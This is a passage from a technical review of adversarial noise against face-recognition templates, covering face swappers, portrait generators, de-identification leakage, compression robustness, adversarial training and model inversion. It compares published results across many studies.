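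These faces retain some of the original person's identity. For an unrelated face, the right person's average rank would be about 500, but here it was between 82 and 194. Noise alone removed less of the identity than the combined attack did. On SimSwap, the right person came first in 79% of cases with noise alone, compared with 30% after the combined attack. The noise-only column is the relevant one for a study of adversarial noise, because the combined attack also includes relighting, which is an ordinary change to a photograph.

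Lyu and colleagues also compared clean and altered photographs directly on three other kinds of recognition network. The full attack cut the average similarity by 0.988 on ElasticFace, 0.980 on CosFace and 0.979 on SphereFace. The remaining similarity was about 0.01 to 0.02, which is what two strangers would have. The swapped faces retained more of the person's identity than that. The swappers' own recognition networks may have been less affected by the attack, or the generators may have pulled unusual templates back towards ordinary ones. The published figures can't separate these explanations, because the team did not report the templates computed inside the swappers.

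*DUNE* (Cho, Ko and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that changes in the template carry over to the swapped face. Its noise has a budget of 16/255 and also comes only from recognition networks. The paper compares this noise with nine other protection methods, measuring for each how often the altered photograph failed to match its owner on a recognition network not used in the attack, and how often a face swapped from that photograph failed to match. The table shows some of the results on CelebA-HQ, with the swap column averaged over four swappers.

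| Method | Altered photograph fails to match | Swapped face fails to match |
|---|---|---|
| DiffProtect | 34.5% | 26.9% |
| TIP-IM | 61.9% | 61.2% |
| PGD | 70.0% | 68.7% |
| AMT-GAN | 86.6% | 87.0% |
| DUNE | 93.8% | 95.1% |

For all ten methods, the two rates differ by no more than 8 percentage points, which suggests that the swappers get little of the identity from anywhere other than the template. Cho and colleagues counted an output with no detectable face as a failure of protection, so the swaps that failed to match still contained a detectable face. The rates don't measure how convincing those faces were. Cho and colleagues warn that their noise may work less well on swappers that extract identity differently, which they did not test.

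These results count against *ID-Eraser*'s claim that recognition networks largely neutralise small pixel changes. The claim may hold for noise aimed at other parts of a generator, but the networks clearly do not neutralise noise aimed at the template.

### Separating the template from the other inputs

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safeguarding Facial Identity against Diffusion-based Face Swapping via Cascading Pathway Disruption* that a diffusion-based swapper can correct errors when an attack changes only the template. They therefore designed their attack, VoidFace, to shift the face detector's box, move the template, and disturb both the attention layers that feed the template into the generator and the generator's inner features.

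Only the first of these clearly acts on a different input. If the box slips off the face, the recognition network receives background, and the output shows nothing about how it responds to a perturbed face. The attention objective is closer to a template attack than it sounds. An attention layer computes "keys" and "values" from the template, and in the paper's formulas both are linear projections of it. If $A$ is the matrix for one of these projections, the noise changes the result by

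$$A f(x+\delta)-A f(x)=A\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)$$

so this objective also rewards moving the template, with more weight on the directions the generator uses most. The argument about error correction seems too strong as well, given that DUNE's noise made 94.9% of swaps fail on Face-Adapter, a diffusion-based swapper.

An October 2026 defence against personalised portraits allows a more direct separation. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Way To Steal My Face*, combined a feature attack on FaceNet and CLIP with a second term that acts on the diffusion process. At each denoising step, a diffusion model predicts the noise to remove. The second term is based on the difference between the predictions for the altered and the clean photograph:

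$$\hat\epsilon(z_t,\,e')-\hat\epsilon(z_t,\,e)$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent, and $e'$ and $e$ are the CLIP features of the altered and clean photographs. The team tested the parts separately, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The similarities below are averages over ArcFace, FaceNet and VGG-Face.

| Generator | No attack | FaceNet only | CLIP only | Both | Both, plus diffusion term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
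| IP-Adapter | 0.382 | 0.246 | 0.243 | 0.175 | 0.036 |
| IP-Adapter XL | 0.582 | 0.222 | 0.217 | 0.167 | 0.126 |
| Infinite-ID | 0.675 | 0.583 | 0.577 | 0.536 | 0.444 |
| PhotoMaker | 0.327 | 0.268 | 0.264 | 0.213 | 0.142 |
| DreamBooth | 0.525 | 0.503 | 0.504 | 0.497 | 0.336 |

In DreamBooth, the clearest case, most of the effect did not come from a changed template. The two feature attacks together lowered its similarity by only 0.028, as expected for a generator that uses neither kind of feature, while the diffusion term lowered it by another 0.161.

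The FaceNet and CLIP columns never differ by more than 0.006. This is harder to explain, because IP-Adapter uses CLIP, so noise built on CLIP should work much better than noise built on FaceNet. The FaceNet noise may have transferred to CLIP unusually well. The diffusion term's effect on the photograph is also unclear. The team enlarges three channels of the latent-sized difference and uses them as if they were a gradient for red, green and blue, without calculating how each pixel affects the term.

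The full attack barely changed the face-quality score for Infinite-ID, from 0.495 to 0.494, or for IP-Adapter XL, from 0.456 to 0.450. Those generators apparently still drew good faces, but the faces looked less like the person. PhotoMaker's score fell from 0.456 to 0.273, which suggests that the attack damaged the faces it drew.

An attack on latents can destroy the face. *Location Matters* (2026) reports that after such an attack on DreamBooth portraits, the detector found no face in 89% of the outputs, so the similarity of 0.09 isn't good evidence of a complete change of identity.

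### When the original person leaks through

De-identification systems use a template to hide a person's identity. FIVA, the system that Rosberg and colleagues attacked, computes an ArcFace template of the person in the picture, picks a fake identity some distance away from it and draws the fake face over the real one. Without an attack, six recognition networks matched the altered face to the original person in an average of 0.17% of cases, at a FAR of one in a thousand.

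Noise can make the original person reappear, probably because the system chooses a fake identity far from the wrong template. If the noise has moved Ana's template far from its usual place, an identity far from the moved template may be close to the real Ana. A face that looks like her is then a sign that her template moved, whereas the same picture from a plain decoder would suggest that it had not.

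The leak depended strongly on the network used to build the noise. When the noise was built with ArcFace itself, about 20% of outputs matched the original person.

| Noise built on | Outputs matching the original person |
|---|---|
| ElasticFace | 8.9% |
| CosFace | 8.5% |
| AdaFace | 7.4% |
| MagFace | 4.3% |
| ResNet-50 trained on objects | 1.8% |
| FaceNet | 1.7% |

One of the six evaluating networks, MagFace, accounts for much of the last two figures. Its match rate was about 6% regardless of which network produced the noise, so noise from the object network probably caused little real leakage.

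Rosberg and colleagues also tested how much of the leak comes through the template. They blurred only the copy of the photograph that goes to the recognition network, and gave the generator the noisy photograph without blur. The leak dropped sharply, almost to zero at the strictest threshold. The generator still received the noise directly, so most of the leak must have come through the template. They ran this test on a version of ArcFace already fine-tuned to resist attack, which leaked less even without the blur. Most of the attacked outputs remained convincing faces, except under one attack based on JPEG compression.

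### Compression, resizing and unseen generators

Noise aimed at templates has often survived light processing. With IDProtector, InstantID's similarity score rose only from 0.231 to 0.241 after JPEG compression at quality 85, and it was 0.216 after cropping of up to 20% of the picture. Song and colleagues had slightly varied the face's alignment during training so that the noise could not depend on one exact crop.

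By contrast, the same JPEG setting almost completely restored the original person after the attack in *Location Matters*. The similarity rose from 0.09 to 0.66, and the share of outputs without a face fell from 89% to 3%. Some latent attacks are less fragile. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) trained its noise to withstand such processing. After JPEG at quality 75, the face similarity was 0.123, compared with 0.420 for unprotected photographs. No method in that comparison survived noisy upscaling, which adds random noise and then redraws the picture at a higher resolution.

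JPEG compression at quality 85 weakened the combined attack by Xiong and colleagues on IP-Adapter XL, the generator used to build the noise. The similarity rose from 0.126 to 0.340, undoing almost half of the protection. On PhotoMaker and DreamBooth, compression made almost no difference. Perhaps part of the noise was fitted closely to IP-Adapter XL and was too fine to survive compression.

Lyu and colleagues report that compression, resizing and rotation hardly affected AIR. However, AIR's JPEG figures for MegaGAN are identical to its uncompressed ones in all five measures, while most of the competing methods' figures changed, so that row may be a copy of the uncompressed results.

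Photographs online usually go through several processing steps, and testing one step at a time can miss their combined effect. In *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) compressed protected photographs at quality 75 and then halved their size. They used SSIM, where 1 means identical, to compare edits made from these photographs with edits made from clean ones. For DF-RAP, a method designed to survive compression on social networks, the score rose from 0.513 to 0.881, so most of the protection was gone. For FaceLock, which includes a face-recognition network in its objective, it rose only from 0.520 to 0.602. They did not test noise aimed purely at templates on a face swapper, so the result is only a warning for that case.

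IDProtector lowered the similarity from 0.565 to 0.153 on IP-Adapter-FaceID and from 0.572 to 0.193 on StoryMaker, neither of which was used in its training. But both generators use ArcFace templates, so these results don't show whether it works against a new kind of recognition network. On the commercial service Jing Gou, whose workings are not public, the similarity fell from 0.672 to 0.131. When Xiong and colleagues retested IDProtector, the PhotoMaker similarity fell from 0.327 to 0.240, or by about a quarter, compared with about half in the original study. They used different photographs and averaged three recognition networks, so the two studies aren't strictly comparable.

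### Tracing a changed portrait back to the backbone

A swapped face can only show how the swapper's own recognition network responded. An investigator can use a portrait from InstantID to study the response of one version of ArcFace, but would have to measure the responses of VGG-16 or a differently trained ResNet-50 separately.

Nearly all of these attacks also push the template away from the source without choosing a target. When the output shows a coherent stranger, the template is no longer close to the source's, but it is not necessarily close to any real person's. The targeted experiment on faces is still missing, and a face swapper would also suit it.

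The investigator can make the attribution much firmer by supplying the inputs separately. Let $c(x)$ be everything the generator takes from the photograph apart from the template, such as landmarks or latents. With the same prompt and the same random noise, the investigator generates four portraits:

| | Other inputs from the clean photograph | Other inputs from the attacked photograph |
|---|---|---|
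| Clean template | $G(f(x),\,c(x))$ | $G(f(x),\,c(x+\delta))$ |
| Attacked template | $G(f(x+\delta),\,c(x))$ | $G(f(x+\delta),\,c(x+\delta))$ |

If the person changes between rows but not between columns, the change comes from the template. If the face breaks up only in the right-hand column, the noise has affected the landmarks or latents, and may have barely affected the recognition network. A change that appears only in the bottom-right portrait comes from the combination of the template and the landmarks or latents. Local InstantID software already computes the template as a separate step, so this test requires no new training.

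## Comparing backbones and training methods

A swapped portrait shows how one recognition network responded to noise. Another network may respond differently because of its backbone, training loss or training photographs. Published comparisons often change several of these at once, so it is hard to tell which one caused a difference.

### Setting up a fair comparison

Investigators should give each network the same photographs of the same people, prepared with the cropping and pixel scaling used in that network's training, and build a separate attack against each one. Noise built against another network partly tests how well noise transfers, and can make a network look far more robust than it is. In *STYLEAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) attacked six convolutional face networks and a Swin Transformer, which relates different parts of an image through attention layers. One of the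 attacks, DiffPrivate, edits faces with a diffusion model. The transformer still matched 49% of the attacked photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) to their owner when the edits were built on the transformer itself, compared with 90% to 97% when they were built on the convolutional networks.

The attack also has to run until it stops improving. Against a ResNet, DiffPrivate left 98% of pairs matching after 10 steps, 42% after 70 and 41% after 250, so stopping at 10 steps would have made the ResNet look almost perfectly robust.

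Each network needs its own verification threshold, chosen so that all networks have the same false-accept rate (FAR). Shapira and colleagues did this at a FAR of 1%. Yang and colleagues used the threshold that worked best for each network on LFW, so their networks may have different FARs. Differences in FAR can make a network look strong against dodging and weak against impersonation, or the reverse.

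Raw similarities are not comparable between networks either, and the cosine shift used earlier to compare two croppings doesn't correct for that. One solution is to divide the change by the network's own spread. Let $\bar s_{\text{clean}}$ be the average similarity between two ordinary photographs of the same person, $\bar s_{\text{att}}$ the average after an attack on one photograph in each pair, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the clean similarities. Then

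$$z=\frac{\bar s_{\text{clean}}-\bar s_{\text{att}}}{\sigma}$$

Suppose an attack lowers the average similarity from 0.70 to 0.40 on network A, where $\sigma$ is 0.10, and from 0.55 to 0.15 on network B, where $\sigma$ is 0.20. The drop is larger on B (0.40) than on A (0.30), but dividing by $\sigma$ gives a $z$ of 3 on A and 2 on B. The attack therefore moved A's templates further beyond their usual variation. For impersonation, the investigator divides the rise in similarity to the target by the standard deviation of similarity among pairs of strangers.

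### Backbone and loss in ordinary networks

Yang and colleagues tested fifteen networks. Some share a loss and others share a backbone, so the results partly separate the effects of the two. The table gives the median size of the smallest noise that changed the decision in an iterative feature attack. Size is the largest change to any pixel value, out of 255.

| Backbone | Training loss | Dodging | Impersonation |
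|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | CosFace | 1.17 | 0.91 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | CosFace | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| ResNet50 | CosFace | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| IResNet50 | CosFace | 1.78 | 1.09 |
| IResNet50 | ArcFace | 1.72 | 1.25 |
| IResNet50 | Softmax | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| IResNet50 | AM-Softmax | 1.41 | 0.92 |

The team concludes that architecture matters more than the loss. The dodging figures support this, as they vary by a factor of 1.5 between backbones with the CosFace loss and by 1.3 between losses on IResNet50. The conclusion doesn't hold for impersonation, where the factors are 1.4 between backbones and 1.5 between losses.

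Even the effect of the training loss is uncertain. CosFace and AM-Softmax both subtract a margin from the cosine for the correct person, yet their dodging results on IResNet50 differ as much as those of any two rows for that backbone. Training settings or thresholds probably explain much of that gap.

None of the fifteen networks had a median as high as 2/255. At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, a white-box attack would defeat nearly all of them, so the differences in the table would disappear.

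Yang and colleagues also recommend larger backbones. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) gives reason to doubt this as a general rule. They attacked face classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four label attacks, at a budget of about 0.64/255. Under this attack, an undefended ResNet-18 correctly identified 19.4% of people on the FaceScrub dataset, while the much deeper ResNet-152 identified 12.2%. On CelebA the figures were 8.4% and 5.0%. At 8/255, accuracy was at or near zero for every network they tested.

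The ranking can also depend on the kind of attack. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) altered facial attributes instead of adding noise, and found ArcFace more robust than two versions of FaceNet. With Yang and colleagues' noise, ArcFace was harder than FaceNet to dodge (1.53 against 1.17) but easier to fool by impersonation (1.20 against 1.31).

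### What VGG-16 and ResNet-50 templates keep

Križaj and colleagues used the Deep Face Decoder to compare VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on images that had not been attacked. Images decoded from VGG templates kept much of the original photograph's pose, accessories and background, which images decoded from ResNet templates largely lost. When something hid part of the face, the VGG images often showed the obstruction as background, hair, clothing or a change in skin colour. The ResNet images showed the informative part of the face and left out the rest.

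The team then grouped 500 LFW photographs of one person by template and decoded each group's average template. With VGG, the groups differed in expression, pose, hats and sunglasses. With ResNet, the decoded faces looked more alike, which suggests that one person's templates vary less. If so, $\sigma$ is smaller for ResNet, and a given drop in similarity is larger relative to $\sigma$.

These differences can't all be credited to the architecture. VGG-16 has about 138 million weights and was trained first with a softmax loss and then with a triplet loss, while ResNet-50 has about 23 million weights and was trained with a softmax loss alone. Their templates also come from different kinds of layer. ResNet's final layer averages over positions in the image, which could explain the missing pose and background. However, 512-number templates taken from VGG-16 by averaging in the same way still produced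 detailed images, so averaging alone is unlikely to be the reason.

The comparison of training losses was better controlled because both networks had a ResNet-50 backbone, one trained with softmax and the other with ArcFace. Pose, lighting, expression and eyeglasses appeared in the decoded images from both, though the glasses and the outline of the face looked different between the two. ArcFace's margin evidently doesn't remove everything unrelated to identity. The team shows example images for this comparison but gives no scores.

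Križaj and colleagues also covered parts of the face with plain blocks. All four decoders drew covered eyes as glasses and covered mouths mostly as open or smiling. The person and their apparent gender remained largely recognisable. The change stayed in the covered region, except that the head also turned slightly with ResNet templates.

The team's explanation is that the networks map even an artificial block to the template of a plausible face, such as one with sunglasses. But the decoders were trained on millions of photographs that included sunglasses and no plain blocks, so they might have drawn glasses for any template with poor information about the eyes. A small classifier could help decide between these explanations. It would be trained to detect glasses from the templates of ordinary photographs, then applied to templates of faces with blocks over the eyes. If it detects glasses,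 the template itself resembles that of a person wearing them.

### Rotated, shifted and shrunken faces

For a numerical comparison, Križaj and colleagues changed one photograph in each LFW pair. They rotated it by 30 degrees, shifted it sideways by 20% of the face box or shrank it to half size. They also fitted a linear correction for each change, like the one described earlier for rotated faces. If $e_i$ is the template of an original training photograph and $e_i'$ the template of its altered copy, the correction is the matrix $M$ that minimises

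$$\sum_i\|e_i-Me_i'\|^2$$

The table gives the percentage of same-person pairs that matched at a FAR of one in a thousand.

| Change to one photograph | VGG-16 | VGG-16, corrected | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | – | 99.3 | – |
| Rotated | 62.0 | 67.8 | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| Shifted | 76.4 | 78.8 | 99.1 | 99.2 |
| Shrunk | 31.4 | 48.3 | 88.9 | 94.0 |

ResNet-50 tolerated all three changes better than VGG. Shrinking harmed both networks most, and the correction recovered about a third of VGG's loss and half of ResNet's. A working system would need to identify which correction to apply, and ordinary alignment removes most rotations and shifts before the photograph reaches the network.

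The table probably exaggerates how much further VGG's templates moved. Only 79.2% of its unaltered pairs matched, so many of those matches may have been close to the threshold, where a small movement can cause a rejection. Average similarities, scaled by each network's spread, would give a better comparison.

### Why this tolerance doesn't extend to adversarial noise

Training can make the template insensitive to rotation, scaling and shifts in two directions while leaving it very sensitive to other changes. Those are only four ways to change a photograph, whereas an attacker can separately change each of the 150,528 values in a colour crop of 224 by 224 pixels.

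Suppose one number in the template equals $0\cdot u+10\cdot v$, where $u$ is the amount of rotation and $v$ is the strength of a faint pattern in the pixels. Rotating the face has no effect on that number, but adding a little of the pattern changes it a lot. A test with rotated faces would never reveal the dependence on $v$, whereas an attack that follows the gradient would find it immediately.

Ordinary face networks behave similarly. Yang and colleagues' ResNet50 was 99.7% accurate on LFW, where pose and lighting vary between photographs, yet noise of 1.59/255 was enough for dodging attacks to succeed on half of the test pairs. The decoded pictures of A. Carr also don't suggest that robustness simply transfers, since ResNet templates gave the less consistent results.

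### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training exposes the network to attacks while it learns. At each step, the training software builds noise against the current network and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked photographs. Yang and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_{\omega,W}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x_i+\eta_i),y_i,W\big)$$

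where $\omega$ stands for the weights of the backbone $f$, $W$ for the classifier on top of it, and $\eta_i$ for the noise added to photograph $x_i$. The inner maximisation is a label attack, so this training could leave a network open to feature attacks.

Adversarial training nevertheless helped a great deal in Yang and colleagues' tests. They trained with a noise limit of 8/255 and nine attack steps, then used feature attacks, as before, to find the smallest noise that succeeded.

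| Loss and training on IResNet50 | LFW accuracy, % | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, ordinary | 99.7 | 1.72 | 1.25 |
| ArcFace, adversarial | 87.7 | 9.89 | 11.42 |
| CosFace, ordinary | 99.7 | 1.78 | 1.09 |
| CosFace, adversarial | 86.2 | 9.83 | 10.02 |

After adversarial training, the attacks needed between five and ten times as much noise, but the ArcFace network's error rate on clean pairs rose from 0.3% to 12.3%, which would be unacceptable at a border gate. TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on clean photographs against stability under attack, gave similar robustness with 91.0% accuracy. Training also takes roughly ten times as much computation as usual because it runs nine attack steps before every update.

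A smaller loss of accuracy is possible if partial protection is enough. Zhong and Deng report that their method, which penalises attacked templates directly, lowers accuracy on LFW only slightly, but it prevents feature attacks only "to a certain degree". In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) report that adversarial training at two strengths lowered face classifiers' accuracy on FaceScrub from 94.3% to 92.8% and 89.1%, and on CelebA from 84.5% to 81.8% and 74.8%.

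*VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust networks for object images with ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture and found that the robust networks were substantially less accurate. Differences in architecture therefore don't fully explain the loss of accuracy.

The training method can reduce the effect of an attack. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) studied networks that recognise places by comparing vectors computed from photographs, much as face networks do with faces. Its method, ARAFT, gave the right place as the top result for 47.3% of attacked photographs on one network and 55.3% on another, while losing less than 5 percentage points on clean photographs. No usable version of plain adversarial training stayed within that limit. Plain adversarial training eventually reached 56.1% and 58.3%, but it overtook ARAFT only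 when it lost at least 13 points on clean photographs. Nobody appears to have tried ARAFT on faces.

Training described as "adversarial" isn't always meant to produce this kind of robustness. In *Adaptive Adversarial Augmentation for Controllable Face Synthesis*, Suri, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use attack algorithms to generate harder training faces, but their stated aim is to improve learning rather than resist malicious noise.

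### StyleAT and the transformer result

Shapira and colleagues designed their September 2026 method, StyleAT, to resist visible edits such as changes of age, pose and lighting. It starts from a trained face network and adds up three versions of a triplet loss:

$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(n,a)-\cos(p,a)+\mu\big)$$

Here $a$ is the template of one photograph, $p$ the template of another photograph of the same person, $n$ the template of the most similar stranger in the batch, and $\mu$ a margin. The first version uses clean photographs. In the second, $a$ comes from a face edited by BoundStyle, the team's own attack, which searches the codes of the StyleGAN3 face generator. The third adds pixel noise of up to 24/255 to the edited face. This objective uses the same similarities as a deployed system, so it needs no classifier.

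The table shows the percentage of 216 same-person LFW pairs that still matched when the attacker had full access to the network, including its defence.

| Network and training | Unaltered | BoundStyle, strength 1 | BoundStyle, strength 2 | BoundStyle, strength 3 | DiffPrivate, strength 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary | 99.1 | 93.5 | 70.8 | 39.5 | 33.8 |
| ResNet, StyleAT | 99.5 | 97.7 | 84.3 | 50.7 | 47.2 |
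| RepVGG, ordinary | 99.1 | 92.6 | 69.4 | 40.5 | 38.0 |
| RepVGG, StyleAT | 99.5 | 97.2 | 84.7 | 54.3 | 50.0 |

StyleAT improved robustness without reducing clean accuracy, and it helped against DiffPrivate, an attack not used in training. The gains were smaller on a second dataset, VGG-Face, where the ResNet's match rate under the strongest BoundStyle edits rose only from 34.6% to 35.3%. The attacker's knowledge also made a large difference. The StyleAT version of RepVGG matched 88.9% of LFW pairs when the attacker built DiffPrivate edits on the ordinary RepVGG, compared with 50.0% when the attacker targeted the StyleAT version directly.

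Results for pairs with the strongest edits are hard to interpret because the edits may change who appears to be in the picture, in which case it may be reasonable for a network to reject the pair. In a study, 181 participants correctly judged about 85% of unaltered pairs, but only 64.8% of pairs with BoundStyle edits at strength 1 and 33.2% at strength 3.

The team tested the trained networks only with the two editing attacks, so these results also provide little evidence about faint noise. They trained one ResNet without the pixel-noise term for comparison. Including the term raised the match rate under DiffPrivate by up to 9.3 points, and the team presents evidence that DiffPrivate also adds imperceptible noise. Under BoundStyle, the term changed the rate by about 1 point at most. Robustness to pixel noise therefore didn't extend to visible edits.

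*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) found a similar limit in two adversarially trained IResNet50 networks and one with a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations. All three remained vulnerable to its attack, which generates a new face instead of adding faint noise.

Among the seven ordinary networks in the StyleAT study, the Swin Transformer did best under the strongest version of each attack on both datasets. With BoundStyle on LFW, it matched 52.6% of pairs, compared with 39.5% to 52.2% for the convolutional networks. With DiffPrivate, it matched 49.1%, compared with 28.7% to 38.0%. Its lead over the best convolutional network was sometimes well within the sampling error, and with only one transformer in the comparison, the lead can't be attributed to the attention layers.

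Training could also explain the difference. According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), Bai and colleagues found in 2021 that a transformer and a ResNet-50 were equally robust to adversarial attacks on object images once the ResNet was trained with the transformer's recipe.

### Recovering images from robust representations

Adversarial training also changes what an investigator can recover from a network's output. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on photographs of objects and animals. They started from one image, $x_1$, and adjusted its pixels to match the representation of another, $x_2$:

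$$\min_\delta\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2$$

$R$, the output of the layer below the classifier, corresponds to a face template. The search used no decoder, no example pictures and no term favouring smooth or natural images.

With the ordinary network, the final image often still looked like $x_1$, although its representation nearly matched that of $x_2$. With the robust network, the final image resembled $x_2$. The robust network gave this result from different starting images, from random noise, and for kinds of objects absent from the training data.

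The formula is a feature attack with no limit on the size of the noise, which explains the difference. With an ordinary network, the search can reach the target's representation by adding faint noise that barely changes the picture. Adversarial training makes many such changes ineffective. When Engstrom and colleagues limited the size of the change, the robust network's representation came close to the target's only when the limit was far larger than the noise used in training. Even under a tight limit, some of the target's features became visible in the image.

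In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) studied classifiers made robust by randomised smoothing, which combines a classifier's answers for many noisy copies of an image. Changing the pixels to raise one class's score again produced recognisable pictures of that class, so the effect is not limited to adversarial training.

If face networks behave the same way, an attack that brings a robust network's template close to the target's would have to make the photograph itself look more like the target. The template and the photograph would then seldom resemble such different people, and a decoded image would be easier to interpret.

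### Have researchers tested this on faces?

No published study appears to have repeated Engstrom and colleagues' experiment with an adversarially trained network that produces face templates. *Inverting face embeddings with convolutional neural networks* (2016) recovered recognisable faces from an ordinary FaceNet by pixel search, but it added smoothness terms and a guiding image to set the pose. A direct test would be fairly easy, since Yang and colleagues' software library includes adversarially trained IResNet50 networks. An investigator could run the pixel search without the smoothness terms or guiding image on one of these networks and on an ordinary counterpart, starting from the same random noise, and ask people to pick the right person from a line-up.

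The closest experiments use face classifiers. In a model inversion attack, the attacker picks a person from the classifier's training set and searches a face generator's outputs for images that the classifier labels as that person. Smith and colleagues ran such attacks on FaceScrub, then used two other classifiers to identify the resulting faces, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training.

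| Attacked classifier | Right person according to ordinary judge | Right person according to robust judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Weaker adversarial training | 67.6% | 93.4% |
| Stronger adversarial training | 43.0% | 90.1% |

The two judges scored the same images but differed on which classifier revealed the most. Each gave its highest scores to images from classifiers trained in a similar way to itself, so neither is a neutral measure of what a person would recognise. The gradients of the adversarially trained classifiers visibly traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face, much as the object experiments suggested they would.

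Torp and colleagues trained face classifiers to rely more on imperceptible patterns, which is the opposite of what adversarial training does. The share of reconstructions that the ordinary judge recognised fell from 84% to 6.5%, which is good evidence that relying on such patterns makes reconstruction harder. The classifiers also became easier to attack with noise. *Robust or Private?* (Mejia, Gamble and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study of small object images, found that adversarial training made model inversion feasible where it had seemed intractable.

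All of these attacks recover people from the training set, but Ana is at risk because her template is in a database, even though she is not in the training set. Ordinary templates already put her at risk if they leak, since trained decoders can turn most of them into faces that pass verification. If robust templates are easier to invert, a thief with the network's weights might need only a simple pixel search, without a decoder or a collection of faces to train it on. The result might also reveal more of her appearance. Until someone runs that test, an operator who adopts adversarial training shouldn't assume it makes stored templates safer, and should protect them at least as strictly as before.

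## Describing the change in terms of facial features and image regions

Viewers have to interpret a decoded face themselves, whichever network computed the template. They may notice different changes, such as a longer nose or a harder expression, and they can't tell how much of the change in the template each one accounts for. Some methods describe the change in words by finding directions in template space that correspond to features such as glasses or nose length. Others mark the pixels that support a match. Researchers developed nearly all of these methods on ordinary photographs, so applying them to attacked ones takes some care.

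### Directions for noses, glasses and pose

If adding glasses shifts most people's templates in the same direction, an investigator can use that direction to measure how strongly any template reflects glasses. Plesh, Križaj and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Interpretable Feature Directions in the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, tried three ways of finding such directions. They used a VGG-16, a ResNet-50 and a 32-layer ResNet trained with the ArcFace loss.

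For local features, they took 163 frontal photographs and pasted one region, such as the nose, from each photograph into the other faces. Using every pairing gives 26,406 pictures per region. For each face, they subtracted the average template of all its versions, which leaves mostly the variation due to the pasted nose. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. To see what a direction $v$ of length 1 meant, they added it to a template $t$ and decoded the result with the Deep Face Decoder:

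$$t'=t+\alpha v$$

On all three networks, the main directions for the nose changed its length, width and bridge prominence. Those for the eye region changed shadows, eyebrow thickness and iris colour. Facial hair was the most important feature of the lower face, which worried the team because people can shave it off.

Two methods were used to find directions for pose, lighting and expression from labelled laboratory photographs. The first subtracts the average template of neutral faces from the average template of, for example, smiling faces. The second fits a linear regression that predicts a label, such as head angle, and uses its coefficients as the direction. For pose, subtracting averages gave usable directions on both softmax networks and a weaker one on the ArcFace network, while regression worked only on the ResNet-50. The average templates for different head angles lie along a horseshoe-shaped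 curve, which a single straight direction can't follow.

Plesh and colleagues named the directions by looking at decoded images, so a decoder error could produce a wrong name. The labels also limit what the regression and averaging methods can find. Serna (2025), in *Discovering Intersectional Bias via Directional Alignment in Face Recognition Embeddings*, used a method that needs no attribute labels. It starts with small groups of similar templates and repeatedly adds the template closest to each group's average direction. The resulting directions combined several attributes, as in one group of young Indian women, and a list of single attributes could easily miss them.

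### How attributes shape distances

Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, measured how much each attribute affects comparisons between people, which finding a direction for the attribute doesn't show. They used five networks and 1,965 people from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. For each attribute, they used at most one photograph per person and compared the template distances between people who shared the attribute with the distances between people who differed in it.

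The score is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of distances. It is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they don't overlap. Most attributes made a statistically significant difference, but every score was well below 1, so no attribute splits the templates into separate clusters.

The team also measured how much each attribute varies between photographs of one person. Baldness varies little and smiling varies a lot. The more an attribute varied within a person, the less it tended to affect distances between people, with rank correlations from −0.57 to −0.66 across the five networks. A movement of a given size may therefore be ordinary along a smile direction but quite unusual along a baldness direction.

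Leroy and colleagues then looked at variation within one person. They generated photographs of 40 synthetic people, changed one attribute slightly at a time and recorded the direction $u(t)$, scaled to length 1, in which each template $t$ moved. Their "invariance energy" is an average over pairs of nearby templates of the same person:

$$\mathcal{E}=\text{average of }\big(1-u(t)\cdot u(t')\big)$$

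An attribute's energy is 0 if the attribute moves every template the same way, and 1 if the movements are at right angles on average. The three networks the team tested this way had high energies for simple image properties such as lighting and contrast, and low ones for head angle and age. Fine-tuning ArcFace and AdaFace networks on variations of one attribute raised that attribute's energy more than fine-tuning on any other attribute did, which supports the team's interpretation that high energy indicates invariance.

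For an attribute with high energy, a direction averaged over other people's photographs may describe Ana's poorly. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* similarly cautions that the attribute directions it used to edit faces may be valid only for small changes.

### SCOUT: named features and edited templates

Vision-language models can name the facial features in a template. *Interpreting Face Recognition Templates using Natural Language Descriptions* (Manojlovska, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP's text encoder to describe the attributes present in a template. *SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, 2026) splits the template into features, names them and uses them to edit the template.

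SCOUT relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features. It approximates each 512-number template $x$ as

$$x\approx\sum_n z_n d_n$$

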